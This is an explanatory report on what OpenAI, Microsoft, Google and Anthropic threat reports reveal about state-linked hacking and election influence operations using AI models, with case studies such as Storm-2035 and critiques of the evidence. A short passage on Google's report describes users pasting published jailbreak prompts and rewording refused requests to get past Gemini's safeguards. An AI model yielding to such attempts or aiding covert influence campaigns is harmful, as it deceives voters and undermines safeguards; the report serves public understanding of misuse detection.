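# What AI companies' threat reports show about state actors' use of AI in elections

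## How AI companies detect state actors, and the first reports of early 2024

A threat-intelligence report is a company's published account of hostile groups it has detected, what they did and how the company responded. Security firms and social media platforms have issued such reports for years. AI companies joined them on 14 February 2024, when Microsoft and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, described five government-linked hacking groups that had been using OpenAI's models. Google and Anthropic later began publishing their own reports. Some of the groups described in these reports try to sway elections, so the reports have become a main public source on whether AI gives a government new power over another country's voters. What AI adds beyond the tools a group already had is called "uplift". The companies have mostly said that uplift has been modest, because AI makes familiar work faster and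 cheaper without giving these groups new abilities or large audiences.

The reports cover two activities, hacking and influence operations. Hacking groups break into accounts and computer systems, usually to steal information. Influence operations are deceptive attempts to sway opinion or politics while hiding who is behind them, typically through fake social media accounts and fake news sites. A government can run both, and can use stolen emails in a propaganda campaign, but the two need different skills, and AI may help one more than the other.

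### From a lead to a ban

The leads that start an investigation often come from outside the AI company. Microsoft's security analysts were already tracking more than 300 hostile groups, 160 of them working for states. *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024) describes how they collected activity from internet infrastructure that they knew these groups used, then passed it to OpenAI so that it could look for misuse of its models. Other leads come from automated tools. Ben Nimmo, OpenAI's principal investigator, starts the day by reading what these tools have flagged overnight, according to a Washington Post profile that the Sun Journal reprinted in October 2024. A lead can also be a post that looks machine-written. An August 2026 instalment of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* described how some AI-generated social media posts had led its staff to a much larger Russian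 campaign, built around a website of copied academic work.

Investigators then look for the cluster of accounts around the first one, and read what the users typed and what the model returned. Much of it is routine work, such as translating a text, fixing code or building a website, which could be done for a propagandist or for anyone else. The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) places a "meaningful share" of threat activity in this "gray zone". So investigators also search the open internet for the model's output. If one Telegram account keeps posting comments that match texts the model wrote for a single cluster of users, that is strong evidence of a link between the two. Investigators can also see how real people responded to the comments.

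Attribution, the judgement of who is behind an operation, is the least certain step. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) describes a case with the usual kind of evidence. The users wrote in Simplified Chinese, reached ChatGPT through VPNs (services that mask a user's location) and kept using terms typical of China's public security system. OpenAI concluded that the accounts "likely" came from China. Motive is a poor guide to who is responsible. In the recorded conversation *Disrupting Malicious Uses of AI* (OpenAI, 2025), Nimmo described an operation that pushed the Kremlin's line on Ukraine and Africa and looked government-run. Investigators then noticed the same users writing promotional copy for unlicensed online gambling, which fitted a public relations firm with several clients better than a government.

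The company then bans the accounts and sends technical indicators, such as web domains, to other companies. A ban doesn't necessarily end the operation. Nimmo recalled one whose social media accounts stopped posting for about ten weeks after OpenAI banned it, then resumed with text from another source. Months later, Anthropic reported that it had caught the same operation using its models.

### February 2024: five hacking groups

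Microsoft names hostile groups after weather, using a system introduced in Microsoft (2023). The second word of a name gives the country: Typhoon for China, Sandstorm for Iran, Sleet for North Korea and Blizzard for Russia. The first word only distinguishes groups from the same country. Microsoft labels a cluster of activity that it has not yet identified Storm, plus a four-digit number, until analysts have high confidence about its origin or identity. One example is Storm-2035, an Iranian operation from the 2024 US election.

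Microsoft had given full names to all five groups in the February report. Forest Blizzard, which Microsoft ties to a unit of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, asked about satellite communication protocols and radar imaging, which have obvious uses in the war in Ukraine. It also asked for help with basic file-handling scripts. North Korea's Emerald Sleet looked for think tanks and experts who study the country, asked about publicly known software flaws, and drafted text suited to spear-phishing (fraudulent messages aimed at particular people). Crimson Sandstorm, which Microsoft connects to Iran's Revolutionary Guard, wrote phishing emails. One was written to look as if it came from an international development agency, and another was meant to lure prominent feminists to a website the attackers had built. The group also asked how to disable antivirus software.

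Charcoal Typhoon, one of the two Chinese groups, researched companies and security tools, debugged code, sought translations and asked about the commands an intruder uses once inside a system. Salmon Typhoon, the other, used the models much like a search engine, asking about intelligence agencies, notable individuals and regional politics. It also translated technical papers and asked how to hide processes on a computer. When it requested code with apparent malicious intent, the model declined.

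Microsoft reported no "particularly novel or unique" techniques and no significant attacks using the models it monitored. OpenAI concluded in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) that its models offer "only limited, incremental capabilities for malicious cybersecurity tasks". That phrase summarises earlier tests in which OpenAI and outside experts had probed GPT-4, its best model at the time, for help with hacking. OpenAI then judged the five groups' behaviour consistent with those tests. This judgement is reasonable but limited, because a list of requests shows what a group wanted but is little evidence of what it gained. Neither company reported whether the phishing emails were sent or whether anyone fell for them.

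According to the Deccan Herald's *Microsoft says it caught hackers from China, Russia and Iran using its AI tools* (2024), neither Tom Burt, a Microsoft vice president, nor OpenAI's head of threat intelligence would discuss the volume of activity or the number of suspended accounts. Burt told Reuters that the hackers were "just using this technology like any other user". A spokesperson for China's embassy in Washington called the allegations "groundless smears".

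This report was about hacking, and nothing the two companies described in it concerned an election. It relates to elections only indirectly, through Forest Blizzard, a group Microsoft links to GRU Unit 26165. In July 2018, US prosecutors charged officers of that unit over the 2016 hack of the Democratic Party. According to the Department of Justice's *Grand Jury Indicts 12 Russian Intelligence Officers for Hacking Offenses* (2018), the unit sent spear-phishing emails to staff and volunteers of Hillary Clinton's campaign, broke into two Democratic Party committees, and planned the release of the stolen documents with a second GRU unit. The indictment does not allege that the hacking changed the vote count or the outcome. A group with that record is worth watching in an election year, but it asked OpenAI's models about satellites. The February finding also fits hacking less well now, since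 Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (2026) says that AI has "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between state teams and lone operators.

### May 2024: five influence operations

OpenAI turned to reporting on propaganda on 30 May 2024, when it published Nimmo's 39-page *AI and Covert Influence Operations* (2024). The report covers five operations that OpenAI had disrupted in the previous three months. Researchers already knew of Doppelganger, Spamouflage and the International Union of Virtual Media (IUVM), but "Bad Grammar" was new. STOIC, an Israeli political campaign firm, ran the fifth operation. OpenAI named it "Zero Zeno", with "Zero" referring to its low engagement and "Zeno" to the founder of Stoic philosophy.

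| Operation | Whom OpenAI tied it to | Work done with the models | Reception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad Grammar | Individuals from Russia | Debugging code for automated Telegram posts; short political comments in Russian and English | Very few likes or replies |
| Doppelganger | People acting for a known Russian operation | Comments in five languages; translating and editing articles | On the forum 9GAG, typically 5–10 upvotes against 15–200 downvotes |
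| Spamouflage | A China-origin operation | Posts and articles, mostly in Chinese; debugging code; summarising critics' posts | In some cases, no visible views except those of OpenAI's own investigators |
| IUVM | People associated with an Iranian organisation | Articles, headlines and website tags in English and French | 10, 76 and 274 followers on three platforms |
| Zero Zeno | STOIC, a firm in Israel | Articles, comments and invented personas | Little beyond its own fake accounts; a YouTube channel with one video and no views |

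Some operators used AI to reduce language mistakes, others to produce hundreds of short comments, and several to write replies to their own posts so that a conversation seemed to be going on. None relied on AI alone. Spamouflage accounts posted AI-written comments, but before and after them they also posted comments in clumsy English that a person had evidently typed. The operators were also often careless. Bad Grammar posted the model's refusal messages as comments, and IUVM published website tags that included the model's reply to the request for them. The model refused Doppelganger's request for cartoons of European politicians.

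OpenAI's central finding was that the five campaigns "do not appear to have meaningfully increased their audience engagement or reach" through its services. Engagement here means recorded reactions such as views, likes and replies, which don't measure changes in opinions or votes. There is decent evidence for the finding. Doppelganger's posts on X typically had about 1,000 shares but no likes or replies, which suggests that fake accounts were sharing them. But the figures cover only posts that OpenAI could find. Meta and X had already removed many of Zero Zeno's accounts, and OpenAI's shorter summary, *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024), concedes that the company does "not always know" how content made with its products is distributed. Meta, which can see how content spreads on its own platforms, published a report the same week. It had also found covert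 operations using AI, and it wrote that this had not affected its ability to disrupt them, according to KQED's *OpenAI thwarts influence operations by Russia, China and Israel* (2024). Meta's report gives OpenAI's finding some support, although an operation that Meta is able to remove could still have had an audience.

Elections were a small part of this activity. In early May, during India's general election, Zero Zeno began posting comments that criticised the ruling BJP and supported the opposition Congress party. OpenAI stopped that activity less than 24 hours after it began. Bad Grammar invented American personas on both sides of politics, many of whom argued against aid to Ukraine. OpenAI had trouble telling whether most of the material was aimed at a particular election or just meant to rile people up, according to OODA Loop's summary of the New York Times' coverage.

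### The Breakout Scale

To grade the five operations OpenAI used the Breakout Scale, which Nimmo had devised in 2020 while at Graphika, a firm that studies social networks. Nimmo went on to lead threat intelligence at Meta and joined OpenAI in February 2024. The scale has six categories, which Brookings' *The Breakout Scale* (2020) defines as follows:

1. The operation stays in one community on one platform.
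2. It spreads either in one community across several platforms, or across several communities on one platform.
3. It spreads across several platforms and reaches several communities.
4. It breaks out of social media altogether, and mainstream media amplify it.
5. Celebrities, political candidates or other high-profile people amplify it.
6. It triggers a policy response or some other concrete action, or it includes a call for violence.

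Bad Grammar scored 1 and the other four scored 2. No operation was rated Category 5 until the reports of 2026. The scale is useful because an analyst can apply it at once, from public evidence, "without having to measure changes in behavior of those targeted", as Brookings' *Ben Nimmo on influence operations and the Breakout Scale* puts it. But differences between low scores can mean little. IUVM ranks above Bad Grammar because it posted in more places, though it had only 360 followers across its three social media accounts.

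More importantly for the question of uplift, the scale measures how far an operation spread, not what AI contributed to it. An operation could reach Category 5 because a politician repeated a claim that a person wrote by hand. Another could use AI to do the same work with half the staff, and its score would not change. Isolating AI's contribution would require comparing an operation's results with and without it. OpenAI made a rough comparison of this sort for Spamouflage, which had rarely reached real people since researchers first described it in 2019 and still wasn't reaching them with AI. The same accounts were posting both AI-written and hand-written material, so comparing the engagement each received would have been a better test, but OpenAI did not do this.

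The scale also suits operations meant to go viral. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations*, a 2026 workshop paper, argues that the scale works badly for operations that do not need wide exposure, such as fake personas that slowly build relationships inside a community. Such an operation might succeed despite a low score.

### What the companies can and cannot see

A company sees only what happens on its own models. Nimmo told reporters in October 2025 that investigators get "just a glimpse" of the activity because groups now use several companies' tools (Axios, *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks*, 2025). Companies see even less when a group runs models on its own computers.

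Even on its own service, a company can describe only the accounts it caught. OpenAI has said from the start that it "will not be able to stop every instance", and neither it nor Microsoft estimated in these first reports how many they missed. The missed accounts probably differ from the ones they caught. An operator who posts the model's refusal messages on Telegram is easy to find, but one who edits the drafts, posts sparingly and keeps the accounts apart is harder to find and probably gets more out of the model. Katrina Mulligan, who leads OpenAI's national security policy, more or less acknowledged this in the Washington Post profile when she described work on actors who make dumb mistakes as practice for catching sophisticated ones. OpenAI had only a handful of full-time investigators at the time. If the missed groups are more capable, the reports understate uplift, and nobody outside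 the companies can say by how much.

The companies also publish only some of the cases they detect. Microsoft called its five groups "a sample of observed activity", and OpenAI's October report, *Influence and cyber operations* (2024), presents "a sample of case studies". Josh Goldstein of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology warned against "over-indexing" on the May report in GZERO Media's *Generative influence* (2024).

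The companies also have an interest in what their reports find. Darren Linvill, who studies disinformation at Clemson University, said of Nimmo, "He has certain incentives to downplay the impact." Nimmo's employer grades the misuse of its product on a scale he invented, which adds to the concern, although he created the scale four years before he took the job and anyone can apply it. Commercial interest can also have the opposite effect, because companies that sell security products have some reason to make attackers look active. When Microsoft published its February findings, the security researcher Gary McGraw complained of companies "selling defensive tools for a problem they are helping to create", as Bajak reported in *Microsoft says Iran, North Korea, Russia and China are beginning to use generative AI* (2024).

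The best reply to these objections is that nobody else has this evidence. *AI Vendor Threat Research And Cybersecurity's Cynicism Problem*, by the market research firm Forrester, concedes that the reports are partly marketing but still urges security staff to read them, because only the model providers can see how attackers use the models. OpenAI can see the drafts and instructions behind a fake account's posts, as well as the operator's other requests, while an outside researcher sees only the finished posts. Some of this evidence could not be found by monitoring social media. One example is the gambling advertisements that exposed a commercial firm. In another case, a user who probably worked for a Chinese government body asked ChatGPT to help draft a proposal for a system to track the travel of Uyghurs, a Muslim minority in China. OpenAI could see the plan but had no evidence of whether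 anyone built the system.

Outsiders can check only part of this. The May 2024 report reproduces many of the public posts and lists web domains, so other researchers could examine the audience themselves, but it only summarizes the prompts.

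## The 2024 US election: Microsoft's election reports and Iran's Storm-2035

The Microsoft Threat Analysis Center (MTAC), which tracks state influence operations, published five reports on the 2024 US presidential election between November 2023 and October 2024. It followed Russian, Iranian and Chinese groups through the websites, videos and social media accounts they ran, so it could compare AI-made material with the rest of their output. OpenAI's investigators could read what operators typed into the company's models, but MTAC usually had to infer from the finished product whether AI had helped to make it.

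### April: deepfakes had disappointed

In Microsoft's *Nation-states engage in US-focused influence operations ahead of US presidential election* (17 April 2024), MTAC reported that Russia, Iran and China had all used generative AI to create content since the previous summer. Accounts linked to the Chinese Communist Party, for instance, had spread AI-generated images during the 2023 Maui wildfires. MTAC found that deepfakes, realistic fake videos of politicians, had not deceived voters on a large scale, despite widespread fears that they would. The states' AI content rarely spread widely, and it fooled people in only a few cases. Fake news stories carrying a real outlet's logo, a typical Russian tactic, drew several times more views and shares than any fully synthetic video MTAC had assessed.

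According to MTAC, adding some AI audio to genuine footage had convinced more people than wholly invented video, and it cost less. Fake audio had generally done better than fake video, partly because it gives people fewer clues that something is wrong. MTAC's example was a recording from Slovakia's election campaign, supposedly of the politician Michal Šimečka and the journalist Monika Tódová. The team also thought that people spot fakes better in public, where they can discuss them with others, than in a phone call or a private message, and that they are better at spotting a fake president than a fake local election worker. In *Russian US election interference targets support for Ukraine after slow start*, a blog post released with the report, Microsoft forecast that simple AI edits and fake audio "will likely have more success" than sophisticated video.

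Outsiders can't check these analysts' judgements, because MTAC published neither the number of incidents of state AI use it had logged nor the view counts behind its ranking. The stories with stolen logos may have done better simply because groups with bigger networks were pushing them. MTAC also warned that any sophisticated deepfake in November would probably be made with a tool that wasn't yet on the market.

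### August to October: staged videos drew the crowds

Microsoft's *Iran steps into US election 2024 with cyber-enabled influence operations*, published on 9 August 2024, reported that nearly all the groups MTAC followed had tried AI. Many had since gone back to older methods, such as simple edits, misleading descriptions of real footage and trusted logos on false stories. A Russian and a Chinese group had used AI but, in MTAC's judgement, achieved "limited to no impact".

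Storm-1516, a Russian group whose method doesn't need AI, drew most of the biggest audiences. Somebody posing as a whistleblower or citizen journalist tells a scandalous story on camera, and the group uploads the video to a channel created for it. A network of fake or friendly websites then covers the story as news. Russian officials and sympathisers share it until Americans repost it, probably without knowing where it began. After Kamala Harris replaced Joe Biden as the Democratic candidate, the group began targeting Harris and her running mate, Tim Walz. MTAC followed that shift in Microsoft's *Russia leverages cyber proxies and Volga Flood assets in expansive influence efforts* (2024), dated 17 September, and *Lead-up to Election Day 2024* (2024), dated 23 October. The table lists some of the Russian videos from the three reports, with the reach MTAC gave for each.

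| Video | Group | How the group made it | Reported reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zombie immigrants massing at the US border | Rybar, a pro-Kremlin military blogging outfit | AI-generated | No figure |
| Harris saying Donald Trump could not "even die with dignity" | Unnamed Russian actors | AI-generated audio in an altered video | Tens of thousands of views on X |
| Supposed Harris supporters attacking a Trump rally attendee | Storm-1516 | Staged | Millions of views |
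| Harris accused of paralysing a girl in a hit-and-run | Storm-1516 | Actor on camera, fake San Francisco news site | Millions of impressions |
| A New York billboard with false claims about Harris | Storm-1679 | Fake billboard; no AI reported | Over 100,000 views on X in four hours |
| A man accusing Walz of sexual assault | Storm-1516, with moderate confidence | Manipulated, by a disputed method | Nearly 5 million views on X in under 24 hours |

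In October MTAC concluded that traditional techniques had "much more impact and reach" than AI content. The figures point that way, but two problems weaken the comparison. The video about Walz has the highest specific view count in the table, but researchers were unsure what kind of manipulation it involved, so it isn't reliable evidence for traditional techniques. The groups also differed in how they spread their work. Storm-1516 had its own websites and, at times, help from staff of the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik. The Harris deepfake drew its tens of thousands of views after an RT correspondent posted it, and it might have drawn many more if Storm-1516's whole network had spread it. Ben Nimmo made a similar point in May, telling KQED that operators without a credible way to put content in front of people are "going to struggle getting it across".

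A comparison of videos also misses AI's less visible uses. In September, MTAC named Rybar among the leading Russian groups using AI to scale up beyond what its staff could do, although Rybar already had people for regional analysis, illustration, mapping and foreign languages. This is the most direct claim of uplift in these election reports, but MTAC gave no figures for the extra output and didn't explain how it knew.

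Chinese groups had mixed results, and MTAC didn't attribute the better ones to AI. Storm-1852 edited short clips from news footage, answered comments and polled its followers, and some of its videos received hundreds of thousands of views. Spamouflage, which used AI images heavily, attacked Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee that autumn and got virtually no response from real people.

### Hacking around the election

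The same reports describe Iranian hacking that was much more closely tied to the election than anything in the February 2024 accounts of hackers using OpenAI's models. In June, Mint Sandstorm, a group run by the intelligence unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, sent a spear-phishing email to a senior official of a presidential campaign. The email came from a former senior adviser's hacked account and contained a link that passed through a domain the group controlled. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, noted in *Iranian hackers ramping up US election interference, Microsoft warns* that Microsoft did not disclose whether the email worked. By October, the group had also broken into a notable Republican politician's account.

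Peach Sandstorm, another group with links to the Guard, got into a county government account in a swing state in May by password spraying, which means trying common passwords on many accounts. The account had few permissions, and Microsoft couldn't tell whether the break-in was related to the election. In April, Cotton Sandstorm had examined election-related websites in some swing states and done limited probing of them. In 2020, Cotton Sandstorm sent Florida residents threatening emails in the name of the Proud Boys, a far-right American group, ordering them to vote for Trump.

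Iran also obtained real documents. US agencies announced on 18 September that Iranian hackers had sent stolen Trump campaign material to people then associated with Biden's campaign and to American news organisations. On 27 September, the Justice Department indicted three members of the Revolutionary Guard over the operation.

Microsoft did not attribute any of this hacking to AI. That fits the finding of modest uplift but isn't strong evidence for it, because defenders who intercept a phishing email can rarely tell whether a model drafted it. In January 2025, Google reported that Iranian hackers were using its Gemini models.

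### Storm-2035

Microsoft and OpenAI both investigated Storm-2035, so their findings cover both the operation's public activity and its prompts. In its August report, MTAC exposed the group as an Iranian network of four websites posing as news outlets. The network was part of a campaign that had run since at least 2020 and included more than a dozen sites in English, French, Spanish and Arabic. One site, Nio Thinker, was aimed at liberals and called Trump a "raving mad litigiosaur". Another, Savannah Time, posed as a conservative local paper. The security firm Mandiant had exposed a third, EvenPolitics, in 2022, but it was still publishing about ten articles a week.

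MTAC inferred from the sites' source code and traces in the articles that the operators were probably using AI tools to write headlines and keywords and to rephrase text stolen from US publications. Rephrasing hid the theft and helped the articles attract visitors from search engines.

OpenAI used Microsoft's findings to search its own service. On 16 August, it announced in *Disrupting a covert Iranian influence operation* (2024) that it had banned a cluster of ChatGPT accounts that week. The operators had used ChatGPT to write articles and social media comments. The articles were in English, typically ran to 700–900 words, and appeared on five websites, some posing as progressive and others as conservative. The comments were in English and Spanish, and some were ChatGPT rewrites of other people's posts. OpenAI's *Operation "STORM-2035"* (2024) traces the comments to more than a dozen personas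 on X and one Instagram account. One persona on X used #DumpTrump and another used #DumpKamala. The network also posted about Gaza, Venezuela and Israel's presence at the Olympics, and mixed in posts about fashion and beauty, possibly to make the accounts look like they belonged to ordinary people.

The Instagram account posed as a supporter of Scottish independence. After OpenAI shared its findings, Meta confirmed that the account was linked to a 2021 Iranian campaign that had targeted users in Scotland. Through its access to the prompts, OpenAI had found a connection between that campaign and the news sites that nobody, including Microsoft and Meta, had publicly reported.

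The operation reached very few people. Most of the posts OpenAI found had few or no likes, shares or comments, and it saw no sign of anyone sharing the articles on social media. The posts in OpenAI's screenshots had between 8 and 207 views, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Caught a ChatGPT-Powered 'Iranian Influence Operation'*, which mistakenly calls the group Storm-1679. OpenAI placed the operation at the low end of Category 2 on the Breakout Scale, because it was active on several platforms but real people did not seem to have picked up its content. One operator asked ChatGPT for an article arguing that being exposed by Microsoft proved Iranian operations had more impact than Russian or Chinese ones, but OpenAI never found the article online.

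Losing its ChatGPT accounts does not seem to have reduced the group's output much, though the comparison is rough. In late October, more than two months after the bans, Microsoft found the network's sites still publishing about eight articles a week each, compared with ten a week at EvenPolitics before the bans. The group may have moved to another model, but Microsoft did not report how it was producing the later articles. Storm-2035 was using ChatGPT again in 2025.

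### OpenAI's October tally

OpenAI's fullest report of the election year, *An update on disrupting deceptive uses of AI* (2024), came out on 9 October. OpenAI said it had disrupted more than 20 operations and deceptive networks since January. Four of them had produced some content about elections in the United States, Rwanda, India and the European Union, and OpenAI put all four in Category 2. The company had seen no "meaningful breakthroughs" in hostile groups' ability to create substantially new malware or build viral audiences.

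These four operations provide limited evidence about state actors, because OpenAI presented only one of them, Storm-2035, as another country's covert operation against an election. An Israeli firm ran Zero Zeno, which briefly posted about India's election. OpenAI linked the Rwandan network to individuals inside Rwanda, who were praising their own ruling party. The fourth, which OpenAI called A2Z, originated in the United States, mostly praised the government of Azerbaijan and may have been a commercial job. None of the report's case studies covers Storm-1516, the Russian group with the largest audiences in Microsoft's reports, so the report provides little evidence on whether AI helps groups that are already skilled at influence operations.

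A2Z is still the best example of how much labour AI can save. Its operators used OpenAI's models to write biographies for fake accounts, analyse other people's posts, and draft and proofread replies in at least 11 languages. OpenAI found around 150 matching accounts on X and Facebook and estimated that an operation of this size would once have needed a large team of trolls. But A2Z didn't attract much of an audience, and the most popular account OpenAI found on X had 222 followers. Relying on OpenAI's models also made the operation fragile. After OpenAI banned it in early June, the accounts it had identified posted nothing through the European, British and French elections. Some resumed in late August, and a few of their new posts looked AI-generated, but that text had not come from OpenAI's models.

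A hoax about AI had the greatest reach of any case in the October report. In June, an account on X posted what looked like an error message from a Russian troll who had run out of ChatGPT credits while arguing for Trump. OpenAI established that its models could not have produced the message, which was not valid code. Posts about it spread at least a thousand times further than the original, and OpenAI rated the hoax near the top of Category 3.

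### From few likes to few votes

Both companies treat low engagement as a sign of low impact, which is sound for Storm-2035's social media posts. Suppose the network published 1,000 posts, each got 207 views, every view came from a different American voter, and one viewer in a hundred switched candidates. That would change about 2,000 votes across the country, and not all in the same direction, since the personas backed both sides. OpenAI did not publish the number of posts, but it would have to be enormous for them to have had a large effect.

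The inference is weaker for the websites. OpenAI looked for people sharing the articles on social media and found none. But Microsoft had observed the operators optimizing their articles for search engines, and visits from searches don't show up as likes or shares. The sites probably had few visitors, but nobody has shown this, and neither company published visitor numbers.

MTAC had argued in April that fakes work best in private, but impact is even harder to measure there because outsiders have no engagement to count. OpenAI ran into this problem with a network that sent gambling links to X users by direct message, and it conceded that its evidence of impact was partial. An election operation that worked the same way could look negligible from outside even if it wasn't. Public engagement figures can also leave out offline contacts. Stop News, a Russian operation in the October report, had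 few followers on X, yet a school in Wales and a church in Yorkshire had announced "information partnerships" with its fake news brands.

High engagement doesn't show an effect on votes either. The Walz video got 5 million views, but surely some viewers didn't believe it and many had already chosen a candidate. Microsoft (2024) nevertheless wrote, in the blog post accompanying its October report, that foreign actors' deceptive content can "significantly impact public perception and electoral outcomes". It based this claim on history and cited no measurement. To measure an effect on votes, researchers would have to know who saw the material and compare their votes with those of similar people who had not seen it. Neither Microsoft nor OpenAI published such a study. Stolen campaign documents would need a different kind of study, because they reach voters through news coverage.

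### The classified assessment

US intelligence agencies completed their own assessment of the election in 2025, and it remains classified. *No evidence of successful foreign meddling in 2024 election, spy agencies found* (Matishak, 2026), published by The Record on 23 September 2026, reports its findings based on anonymous sources who knew them. The agencies found no evidence that any foreign adversary had successfully interfered in the 2024 presidential election, but they concluded that Russia, Iran and China had each run influence campaigns. Russia's was the most significant and sought to help Trump and hurt Harris, while China aimed at specific races.

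Those two findings are compatible only if "interference" means something narrower than trying to sway voters. Matishak does not define the word, but the context suggests that it covers hacking election infrastructure and tampering with votes or the count. Matishak compares the assessment with the agencies' studies of the 2020 and 2022 elections, which found that foreign governments chose not to attempt such technically difficult attacks because they thought influence campaigns worked better. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, made the same distinction when he referred to "election infrastructure or vote counting".

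The assessment gives some reassurance about voting systems, but it doesn't support the companies' finding that influence operations had little effect. An intelligence agency can establish that nobody altered the count without learning whether a video changed anyone's mind, and Matishak's sources described no attempt to measure this effect. They also reported no finding about AI. The agencies were due to declassify the assessment in 2025. In September 2026 the sources expected a public version soon, but none seems to have appeared by early December.

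## Google's January 2025 report and the reports of 2025

On 29 January 2025 Google published *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI*, a report on how government hackers and propagandists used its chatbot, Gemini. It was written by the Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG), which tracks these actors across Google's services. Microsoft and OpenAI had described five hacking groups a year earlier, while GTIG found dozens and also examined influence operators.

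### Matching accounts to known groups

Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) searched Gemini's users for the technical signals it uses to track the infrastructure of groups it already knows. Analysts then reviewed the prompts with help from a language model. The attribution is probably sound, since it rests on evidence from outside Gemini and doesn't depend on what users typed. But the method can't detect a group GTIG has never identified, or an operator who signs in from a machine with no known history. GTIG also looked only at the Gemini web application, which leaves out anyone who reached the models through their own software.

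| Country | Hacking groups | Influence groups | Main uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran | More than 10 | 8 | Phishing material, research on defence experts; articles, translation, search optimisation |
| China | More than 20 | 3 | Scripts and troubleshooting for network break-ins; research on US and Taiwanese politics |
| North Korea | 9 | None reported | Research on targets, malware, job applications |
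| Russia | 3 | 4 | A little coding help; research, translation, campaign planning |

The hacking groups from these four countries total at least 44. GTIG found groups from more than 20 countries, so the overall total is at least 61.

Iran was the heaviest user in both activities, and its influence operators sent three quarters of all the prompts that GTIG linked to influence operations. Google published no totals, so that could mean hundreds of prompts or hundreds of thousands. Heavy use is also weak evidence of success. Russia had the largest audiences in Microsoft's 2024 election reports, yet its hackers barely appear in Google's data, and most of what they did on Gemini looked harmless. Google speculated that the hackers may have been avoiding American platforms that could monitor them, using Russian tools, running models on their own machines or favouring another Western company's model.

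### What the groups asked for

The hackers mostly wanted help with code, explanations of publicly known software flaws, and background on organisations they might attack. Some asked how to avoid detection once inside a network. Google compared the Chinese groups' requests to those of an IT administrator trying to save time. North Korean groups drafted cover letters, probably for a scheme that places workers with false identities at Western companies.

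APT42 accounted for over 30% of the Iranian hackers' use of Gemini. (APT stands for "advanced persistent threat", an industry term for government-backed hackers.) Google had previously linked the group to phishing attempts against US presidential campaigns. APT42 used Gemini to research individual defence and policy experts, write phishing material, tailor text to a US defence organisation and translate text into fluent English. An attack on a campaign official would need similar preparation, but Google did not report that APT42 had used Gemini for one. The only election the report mentions is Iran's own, which came up in texts that influence operators were translating into Farsi.

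The influence operators used Gemini at most stages of their work. They researched current events and people, then drafted articles or rewrote existing ones in a chosen tone. Iranian operators asked Gemini to rewrite a text about immigration and crime in a particular style or tone, to make English text sound native, and to draft a French headline that would get clicks. For distribution, they asked for titles that would rank well in search engines and for ways to increase engagement on social media. Russian operators planned content for different platforms and regions. About half of the Russian influence activity came from a group tied to a consulting firm that works with the Russian government, and about 40% came from actors linked to organisations once controlled by the late oligarch Yevgeny Prigozhin.

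A few users tried to get past Gemini's safeguards. They pasted in prompts that others had published for this purpose, reworded a refused request or sent it again. Google reported that these attempts failed, and one group that wanted an attack tool gave up after a refusal. These failures are only weak evidence that the safeguards were strong, because Google observed no original or persistent attempts.

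### "Not yet the game-changer"

Google concluded that AI was "not yet the game-changer it is sometimes portrayed to be". GTIG looked for new techniques and capabilities, and found people doing familiar tasks more productively. The conclusion would not have held if GTIG had found a group using Gemini for a new kind of attack, a weak group suddenly working at the level of a strong one, or a propaganda network that had automated its work from research to posting.

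Greater speed would not have contradicted Google's verdict, because Google accepted that AI lets these groups "move faster and at higher volume". The verdict is easy to satisfy, since it would hold whether a propaganda site doubled its output or gained nothing. It might not reassure an election official facing twice as many false articles.

Google also had little evidence about audiences. The report gives no engagement figures for text generated with Gemini. It does have evidence on DRAGONBRIDGE, Google's name for the Chinese operation Spamouflage, which had been posting videos with AI-generated newsreaders on YouTube since 2022. These videos drew no significantly higher engagement from real viewers, but DRAGONBRIDGE had made them with AI tools other than Gemini and had never had much of an audience.

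### OpenAI's political cases of 2025

OpenAI published three reports in 2025, in February, June and October. Unlike Google, it scored individual operations and gave some reach figures. The table lists the cases closest to elections or party politics that OpenAI traced to Iran, Russia or China. OpenAI often established only the country of origin, which doesn't prove that a government was in charge.

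| Operation | Probable origin | Political content | Reported reach | Breakout Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsored Discontent (February) | China | Spanish-language articles criticising both main US parties | News sites in Peru, Mexico and elsewhere; readership unknown | 4 |
| Storm-2035 (June) | Iran | US, UK, Irish and Venezuelan politics | 150–350 views for a typical post; no likes, shares or comments | 1 |
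| Helgoland Bite (June) | Russia | Germany's 2025 election | 1,755 Telegram subscribers; over 27,000 followers on X | Upper 2 |
| Uncle Spam (June) | China | Both sides of the US tariff debate | Few or no likes on most posts | 2 |
| Nine—emdash Line (October) | China | Claims that Philippine President Ferdinand Marcos used drugs and manipulated elections | Little or no engagement; replies often came from the network itself | 2 |

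Storm-2035, the Iranian network that OpenAI had banned during the 2024 US campaign, was active again within months. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025), published in February, describes five ChatGPT accounts used to write for the network's websites and X accounts. One of the five was also used to write for IUVM, an Iranian operation that researchers had treated as separate. That account's operator seems to have reworded ChatGPT's articles before publishing them, possibly to avoid detection.

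By June the network was using ChatGPT to write about a dozen tweets at a time from prompts in Persian. Its fake accounts on X posed as residents of the countries they discussed, often with photos of young women whose faces were hidden behind their phones. They criticised the Trump administration in Spanish, backed Scottish independence and Irish reunification in English, and praised Venezuela's government. The operators had learned to keep their lines of work separate, though one account that usually posted about Scotland in English switched to Spanish, probably by mistake. OpenAI found no real users spreading the posts.

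Helgoland Bite was OpenAI's only case about the German election of February 2025. Its operators ran a Telegram channel posing as independent local news, and a website in the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian sites, regularly copied the posts word for word. Their X account, which had 27,000 followers, supported the far-right party Alternative for Germany (AfD). The operators also asked ChatGPT how to contact German opposition activists and bloggers, and used it to translate messages about posting times and payments, which suggests that they were dealing with other people. OpenAI didn't report how many views the posts received or whether the followers were real, so the operation's reach is harder to dismiss than Storm-2035's.

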